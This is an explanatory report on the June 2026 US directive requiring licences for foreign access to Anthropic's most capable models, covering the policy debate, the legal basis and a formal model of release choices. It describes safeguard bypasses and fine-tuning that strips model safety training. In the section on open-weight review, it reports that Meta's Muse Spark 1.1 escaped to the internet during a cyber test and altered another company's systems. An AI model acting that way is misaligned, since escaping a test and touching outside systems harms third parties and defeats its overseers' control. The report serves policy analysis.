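# US export controls on access to frontier AI models, and whether they make democratic countries less safe

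## The claim and the steps it depends on

Export controls require a government licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The United States has applied them for decades to technology with military uses, and in recent years to the advanced chips that companies use to train AI. In June 2026 it applied them to AI models for the first time.

The order concerned frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples. A model drops out of this group when better ones appear, although it can still do everything it did before.

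On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This order, the June directive, also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again before lifting the requirement on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

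Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. An order about exports could therefore block Anthropic's own foreign engineers from accessing the models.

Critics say that US export controls on frontier AI models make democratic countries less safe, because users who lose access to a supervised model, or no longer trust that they can keep it, will switch to models that nobody supervises.

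### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI model consists largely of its weights, numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The weights of a hosted model stay on computers that belong to the developer or a partner, such as a cloud company. A user sends a request through a website or an API (a way for one program to call another) and receives only the answer. Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can filter it, record it, close a suspicious account, fix a weakness for all users at once, or stop the service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and monitored use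 to shut down attacks. Hosting also made it possible to withdraw the model quickly. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter the model. Most of the capable ones now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch, even though people often call such models open-source.

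Requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer, so the developer cannot monitor them, and the copies survive even if the developer deletes the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible for this reason. A company can still rent out an open-weight model on its own servers and monitor its customers, but a customer it turns away can run the same weights elsewhere.

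Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the effect of the training remains, and fine-tuning, a short further round of training, can undo it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues that did this with ten examples for less than $0.20. However, they ran that attack through OpenAI's API, on a hosted model that customers could fine-tune. Hosting gives a provider the means to control a model, but the provider still has to use them well. NVIDIA, Microsoft and dozens of other companies made a similar point in a public letter reported by CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, saying that intruders can breach closed models too and that such models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

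### Access, weights and chips

Governments have considered three different policies under the heading of AI export controls, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

Limits on foreign access to hosted models stop people abroad from sending requests to a model whose weights stay on the provider's computers. The June directive is such a limit, and the critics' claim is about limits of this kind.

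Limits on weights stop a developer from transferring or publishing the model itself. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule as a precedent. That rule extended controls to weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Beijing is also considering export controls on Chinese models, and Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that these could cover open-weight ones. Foreign users who lose access to US models could then have fewer Chinese models to turn to.

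Limits on chip exports make it harder for a rival to train and run its own models, but they do not determine who may use an existing one. Chinese AI researchers complained to two visiting journalists in May 2026 that they lacked computing power, which an article in Lawfare takes as a sign that the controls are having an effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, answer that the Chinese lag narrowed during three years of chip controls. Both observations can be true, since a laboratory short of chips can still catch up, though more slowly. But neither shows what a company in Toronto does when it loses access to its hosted model. Chip controls and limits on model access can even conflict. Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, was promoted with the complaint that Canadians could not use the American models while loopholes let the chips behind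 them go to China.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A restriction removes access to hosted models, or the trust that access will last.
2. Users move to open-weight models.
3. Those models have weaker safeguards, or safeguards that users can remove.
4. Democratic countries end up less safe.

The loss of access is easy to document. Chatham House reports that the European Union obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later. A loss of trust is harder to establish, but it matters more because access returned within weeks, while distrust could last for years. Contracts, procurement rules or surveys in which foreign buyers cite the risk of a cut-off would support the claim. Evidence that the same buyers returned on the old terms without arranging alternatives would count against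 it.

Substitution, a user's move to another model after losing access to the first or trust in it, should show up in usage data as a change after 12 June. Comparing countries would help separate distrust from lost access, because Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too. Foreigners had more reason to fear a repetition, so a larger shift among them would point to distrust. Anthropic's remaining models and those of its competitors stayed online, however, so users may simply have moved to another hosted model. They may also have moved to save money, in a trend that began long before June. Either finding would weaken this step of the argument.

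Researchers can settle much of the claim about safeguards by giving hosted and open-weight models the same harmful requests, then fine-tuning the open-weight models and repeating the requests. The claim fails if the hosted models comply as easily. It is also much weaker if the open-weight models aren't capable of the harmful task, because missing safeguards then matter little. So the capability lag, which is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones on a given kind of task, matters as much as the safeguards. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the lag is four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

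The final step needs a mechanism by which moving users to open-weight models causes harm. Most people whom a restriction drives to these models are not attackers (a Canadian software firm that downloads GLM, for example), and an attacker who wanted an unsupervised model could already download one before June. Harm would have to come about in some other way. Defenders with weaker tools might find fewer flaws, which would show up as slower repairs. Providers might no longer see traffic in which they would have noticed an attack, and the evidence would be attacks that no provider was in a position to see. A firm that runs a less protected model might be easier to trick through it, which would lead to break-ins through the firm's own AI system. New users might also bring money and engineering work to open-weight models, which would then improve sooner for everyone, including attackers, and the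 evidence would be a shrinking capability lag.

Assessing the claim also requires asking what would have happened otherwise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger already posed by existing models and other technologies. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. An access restriction is harder still to judge, because any harm from substitution has to be weighed against the attacks that the restriction delayed or prevented.

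### Restriction as a mistake

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, from August 2026, is the best-known version of the view that restriction backfires. Its main point is that a government or company can restrict access to a particular model but not to the capabilities it has. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it gave access only to a small group of organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same code with older open-weight models, many of them working in parallel. The institute also argues that users shut out of American models take whatever else is available. Its example is GLM 5.2, a free Chinese model released the day after the June directive. Hackers on Russian-language platforms soon discussed removing its safety controls.

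Graylin, of Stanford, and Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, focus on trust. Once Washington shows that access can vanish overnight, they argue, every foreign government learns that depending on American AI is risky, and the most readily available alternatives are Chinese and open. They point to three announcements that followed the directive within about two weeks: GLM 5.2; a model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro built on Alibaba's Qwen; and a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, advertised as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." They describe all three as responses to American policy. The first two models, at least, can hardly have been developed in response, since nobody trains and releases a large model within a day or two. The announcements do show that sellers saw a marketing opportunity, but not whether customers followed.

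There is also a tension in R Street's argument. If open-weight models already find the same flaws as Mythos, the restriction was useless against attackers, but foreign defenders also lost little by going without Mythos. The more the restricted model mattered, the more plausible it is that the restriction both harmed defenders and delayed attackers. Neither text makes the whole four-step argument or goes as far as concluding that democracies become less safe. R Street defends open development and wants more American open models, while Graylin and Rosenwasser worry chiefly about the US AI industry and economy.

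Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, comes closer to the claim. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, published two months before the directive, argues that restricting access moves risk elsewhere. Gomes expects that when people lose access and have no "governed alternatives", such as monitored cloud services at subsidised prices, some will use unauthorised tools and others will turn to providers outside Western rules. Their activity then moves to places where almost nobody can audit it. If such alternatives exist, Gomes expects more users to stay where they can be audited, except those who set out to evade oversight.

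Gomes argues for this claim from indirect signs and does not measure it. The signs are a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips, the more than two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The smuggling case concerns chips, the Hugging Face figure has many possible causes, and the survey concerns employers' bans. None of them covers users who lost access to a hosted model. The paper is also mainly about restrictions on open-weight models, so it applies to the June directive only by analogy.

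### Restriction as a way to buy time

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that limiting access to the most capable models gives defenders a head start. AI now finds software flaws faster than people can repair them, because each repair must be tested before it is safe to install. If trusted defenders get a model first, they can find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes before attackers have the same capability. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that attackers have stronger incentives to adopt new AI tools than most defenders and face fewer obstacles, so releasing a model to both at once favours attackers.

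The capability lag limits this benefit. Ee and Kraprayoon put the lag at about eight months for open-weight models in general, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put it at three to seven months for Chinese models. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten it. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have matched American models within months partly through distillation, and that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through a vendor. A head start of a few months is valuable only if defenders use it, and Ee and Kraprayoon warn that hospitals, utilities and ports often lack the staff and money to do so.

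They wrote four days before the June directive, about selecting users by their role in defence, and they want allied defenders included. The directive selected users by nationality, so their case is not a defence of it. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the directive by the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But the directive also excluded Canadians, Britons and the foreign cyber defenders who would need the head start.

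### Dependence as the danger

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, write that for a country with no frontier developer, access to the best models is "a privilege granted by the producing state", which that state can withdraw within days and without regard to alliances. Such a country faces withdrawal risk, the chance that a government or provider cuts off a model a user depends on. This risk grows as frontier models become more important to defending power grids, hospitals and banks. Woodward and Rogoyski call the exposure prospective for now, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems.

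This position depends on only the first of the four steps. A country whose defenders lose a tool in the middle of an attack is less safe even if nobody there ever downloads an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski want countries to gain a measure of AI sovereignty, the ability to keep using and governing AI without another state's permission. Almost no country can afford to train a frontier model, so they recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capability and, as a hedge, open-weight models that a country can run on its own computers. The four-step argument, by contrast, treats a move to open-weight models as a danger.

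## What the US government ordered, and on what authority

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the version with fewer safeguards, released only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general release with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied.

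Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of those safeguards. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted within about a day. On Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter's central sentence, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), applied the licence requirement to every destination until further notice. The Commerce Department also threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic shut both models down that night.

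After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, which lifted the licence requirement for the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. A Briton working for a listed US company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a British security team in London still could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed blocked.

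Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. According to 9to5Mac, his letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for security weaknesses itself, report malicious use and work with officials to develop release protocols for later models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

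Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. When the controls ended, only the approved US organisations had it, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on wider access for Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Lifting the licence requirement therefore did not automatically restore allied defenders' access.

Published accounts disagree on several of these dates. Rasser puts Fable 5's return on 30 June, the day the controls ended, but Anthropic's own notice gives 1 July. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew a report that it had returned around 18 June. Chatham House dates the shutdown to 13 June, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, published at 12:25 a.m. that day, reported that it had happened late on Friday. The public therefore went without Fable 5 from the night of 12 June until 1 July, or about 18 days.

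### The reported bypass and the quarrel over it

In his letter, Lutnick called the danger from foreign military intelligence services an "unacceptable risk", according to Freifeld, who saw it for Reuters. The reported bypass made that fear more concrete because anyone could buy access to Fable 5, and only its safeguards kept buyers from using the underlying model's cyber abilities. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Semafor, officials also worried that Mythos had reached partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Axios reports that, according to the administration, Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

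Anthropic disputed how much the bypass mattered. In a statement on 12 June, it objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and warned that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. After two weeks of testing, the company reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws that Amazon's report said Fable 5 had found. If that is right, attackers could still get from other models what this bypass would have given them, even with Fable 5 blocked.

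That finding comes from the company whose product was at stake, and the government has not published its own evidence. Rasser notes that it is unclear whether any third party checked Amazon's claims. Anthropic's comparison also covers only what Amazon found, and officials could reasonably have feared a wider failure later. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expects somebody eventually will.

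The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops harmless programming requests more often. The company also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, the department's technical staff thought better of the original safeguards than Lutnick's order suggests.

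No agreed standard for judging jailbreaks existed in June. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale, which would rate a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, though Anthropic designed the scale after the dispute.

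Many observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to prevent their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company is fighting in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser whom Kahn quotes, could not tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or reflected extreme hawkishness. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expresses the same uncertainty. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn also quotes, blamed the company's marketing, saying that a firm that presents its product as "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it.

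The administration restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, which weakens the theory that it was simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. But it only made a request of OpenAI, before the model launched, rather than issuing an order after launch as it had with Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) is severely critical of the president but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

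### How a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. For most items, a company can check these regulations to see whether it needs a licence.

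The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop US firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often come before a public rule. Lutnick used one to cover every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

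His letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown sets out. One is a section of the Act that covers interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in listed countries.

Deemed-export rules extended the order to foreign persons inside the United States. Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, as many as 70% of technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born. The directive excluded a smaller share, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents.

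Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in America. Business users were also hard to identify, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows. A company may build a model into its programming tools or sales software, which then send requests automatically for whoever is using them. Anthropic sees an American firm's account even if the user is a contractor in Toronto. Because a mistake could have led to criminal charges, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

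A narrower order would have been easier to obey. When Lutnick restored the listed organisations' access, he also exempted their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation it was serving.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating a user's exchange with a hosted model as an export is a considerable stretch.

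The difficulty is that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS has generally taken release to mean handing over something that reveals how the technology works. It explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States source code (the instructions a programmer writes) can be a deemed export, but giving that person object code (the version a computer runs) cannot. A Fable 5 user receives neither the model's code nor its weights. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 said remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that the bureau still has them on its website.

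The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the regulations do not treat object code as source code just because engineers can, with much labour, reconstruct the source code from it.

Another possibility, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. A related argument in Just Security is that frontier models can probably generate technical information that export law restricts, although lawmakers designed the rules for single transfers between known parties. However, Lutnick imposed his requirement on the models as a whole, without naming any restricted information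 they might produce.

Lawyers have also questioned whether a model is "technology". The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter named no such item. A further exception covers software that its maker has already disseminated widely. This poses a problem for the government, because if letting the public use Fable 5 releases the technology, Anthropic has arguably published it.

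Access to the weights themselves, by contrast, is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers, or at least those who work with the weights, and weaker for customers abroad. Yet the stated danger was misuse by foreign intelligence services, which would most likely have gained access as customers.

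The order's worldwide scope also raised doubts, because the military intelligence rule names particular countries and Lutnick used it to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of diversion a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

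Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, raised these problems with Lutnick on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review took place and that the law required none.

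Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Lutnick lifted it a week later, which may leave a court with nothing to decide. Congress could settle whether BIS can regulate remote use by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that power. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks the power today. This legal uncertainty offers foreign customers little protection, since Anthropic obeyed the order within hours and no court had ruled on it before it was lifted.

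### Review before release

Ten days before the directive, on 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a gentler procedure. It asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the White House reportedly shortened the period after lobbying. According to Just Security, the order instructs the National Security Agency, with other agencies, to develop secret tests of models' cyber abilities. The agency also sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", subject to review.

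Participation is formally voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that under one clause nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but that the same section creates the government benchmark a mandatory system would need.

OpenAI was the next company to restrict its newest model, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. For the next few days, ordinary customers anywhere could use neither company's newest model. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The government did not use an export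 control letter in this case, so the legal doubts about hosted models did not arise.

By mid-July officials were also deciding which organisations could use new frontier models early, according to two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. These accounts could both be true if the government selects the early users but formally leaves the final launch to the company. In that case, a foreign organisation seeking early access would depend on officials in Washington as well as the developer.

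The administration completed the review framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. Industry executives considered it risky to skip a voluntary review if the government might raise safety concerns afterwards.

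Critics say the result is in effect a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, takes much the same view. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this reading, though a company might also accept a short delay because it shares the government's concern or wants its goodwill. The Center for American Progress does not object to government power over dangerous models as such, but it wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

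Secrecy makes the consequences for allied countries hard to judge. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 13 October 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished, and that it was unclear which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access in June, according to Chatham House, but no terms had been published by mid-October. An ally that wants Mythos-class tools for its own defence cannot look up what it must do to get or keep them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the test questions secret but publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review, so that developers would at least know when a review applies.

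### Why published weights largely escape

American export law has long exempted published material. Technology that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction generally falls outside the Export Administration Regulations. A developer that posts its model's weights for free download on those terms takes them out of export control.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 preserved that exception. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, which according to Gomes was about twice the computing used for the most advanced models of the time. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* confirms that open-weight models were outside the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Officials promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI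 Diffusion Rule* found no indication of what form it would take. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a year later, no rule covering model weights was in force.

A Canadian firm that downloads a Chinese model from its developer's servers in China is not receiving an American export. Washington can put pressure on such developers in other ways, and Uren expected in July that it would add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to them. That might slow their next models, but it would not remove the weights already in circulation. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, since a developer loses control of a model's weights once it has published them.

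A rule against publishing model weights would also face a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

Hosted models may thus be subject to a sudden licence requirement or a review before release, while open-weight models are subject to neither. This is the case even though providers can monitor hosted models, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Cautious foreign buyers therefore have a reason to prefer open weights, regardless of price or quality.

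In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, criticizes this difference on safety grounds. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy also considers such restrictions a terrible idea, but the administration went further and exempted open models from review. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same scrutiny.

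The case for early testing is, if anything, stronger for open models than for hosted ones, because a bad result can keep open weights out of circulation only before they are published. The usual objection is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into another model. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since fine-tuning a hosted model normally happens on the provider's computers, where the provider can inspect it or refuse. But a review can also measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed.

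Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy would ban models that fail safety review, and expects the ban to work mainly through the large American cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face, which are all subject to US law. Determined attackers could still find copies, but ordinary businesses would mostly avoid them. For servers and developers outside US jurisdiction, MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China and suggests making safety review a condition of selling in the US market. These measures would have little effect on a Canadian company using a Canadian data centre unless Canada adopted the same rule.

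## Formal models of when restriction helps attackers more than defenders

An access restriction delays some users more than others. An intelligence service that loses its account can steal a model or use a foreign one, while a hospital's security team has to wait for a model it can lawfully obtain and run. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this difference mathematically to examine when withholding an AI model delays defenders more than the attackers it targets.

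### Actors, policies and rates

Commey divides the people who might use a powerful model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, have the means to look for a substitute when they cannot get the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly lack those means, and their number grows as public access becomes cheaper and easier. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect their own systems.

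A developer with a finished model chooses among four release policies:

- Controlled access: the model stays hosted, or the developer admits only approved users.
- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards.

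Under controlled access, people without the model look for a substitute good enough for their task. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries find one at a constant rate of λ_S a year, and defenders at a constant rate of λ_D a year. The average wait is 1/λ, so Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

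Adversaries might find a substitute faster because more routes are open to them. If someone can obtain a substitute through several independent routes, their overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route. Commey's list of routes includes independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by foreign developers. A hospital can lawfully use only some of these. Adversaries may also try harder. In an extension of the model, each group chooses how much effort to put into searching, and its rate rises with the value it places on access.

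### Who loses more access

To compare the groups over time, Commey adds up how long each can expect to have a substitute, giving less weight to later access. Access at time t counts for e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. Commey sets ρ at 0.35 a year, so a day of access one year from now counts about 70% as much as a day today.

Someone who finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on. The discounted value of all that access is e^(−ρT)/ρ. Since T is uncertain, the next step is to average over all possible waits. With a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). Discounted access is therefore:

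A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) equals 1 − ρ/(λ + ρ), so it increases with λ. The group that finds substitutes faster therefore has greater discounted access, and a restriction favours adversaries in access exactly when λ_S > λ_D.

With the baseline rates, A is about 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. For anyone who had the model from the start, A would be 1/ρ, or about 2.86. The restriction therefore reduces access for both groups, but by more for defenders (0.95) than for adversaries (0.77). A government might still accept the larger loss to defenders if an adversary with the model does far more damage than a defender with the model prevents.

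### What publication adds after one year

Commey also calculates how much publishing the weights would add to each group's capability by a chosen date. Publication adds capability only for groups that still have no substitute, and the chance that a group has none after t years of restriction is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q units of capability, publication adds q·e^(−λt) on average. With q set at 1 for every group, the results after one year are as follows.

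| Group | Rate per year | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | near 0 | nearly 1 |

Publication adds more to defenders' capability than to sophisticated adversaries', because those adversaries are more likely to have found an equivalent anyway. But it also gives opportunistic attackers almost the whole capability, which can make publication harmful overall. Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. Publication then leaves defence ahead by 0.11 before counting the opportunists. That lead disappears if a unit in their hands does even 12% as much harm. Commey adds a further penalty for publication because nobody can recall published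 weights.

The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. Commey's baseline makes it slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10 units) than to defenders (0.95). After a year, publication still adds more for defenders (0.47 units) than for adversaries (0.43). But over periods shorter than about seven months, it adds more for adversaries, since few of them would have found a substitute by then. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, publication can favour adversaries heavily. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, it adds 0.82 units for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders.

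In a simplified version of Commey's model, publication is better than controlled access once the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, λ_S, exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ). Here θ is the annual advantage of control when adversaries never find a substitute, as a fraction of the annual harm they would do with the model. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, an average wait of a little under three years. If θ is 0.9, publication is better only if adversaries find substitutes within about four months on average. When opportunistic misuse or the loss from irreversible release is high enough, θ reaches 1 or more, and control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

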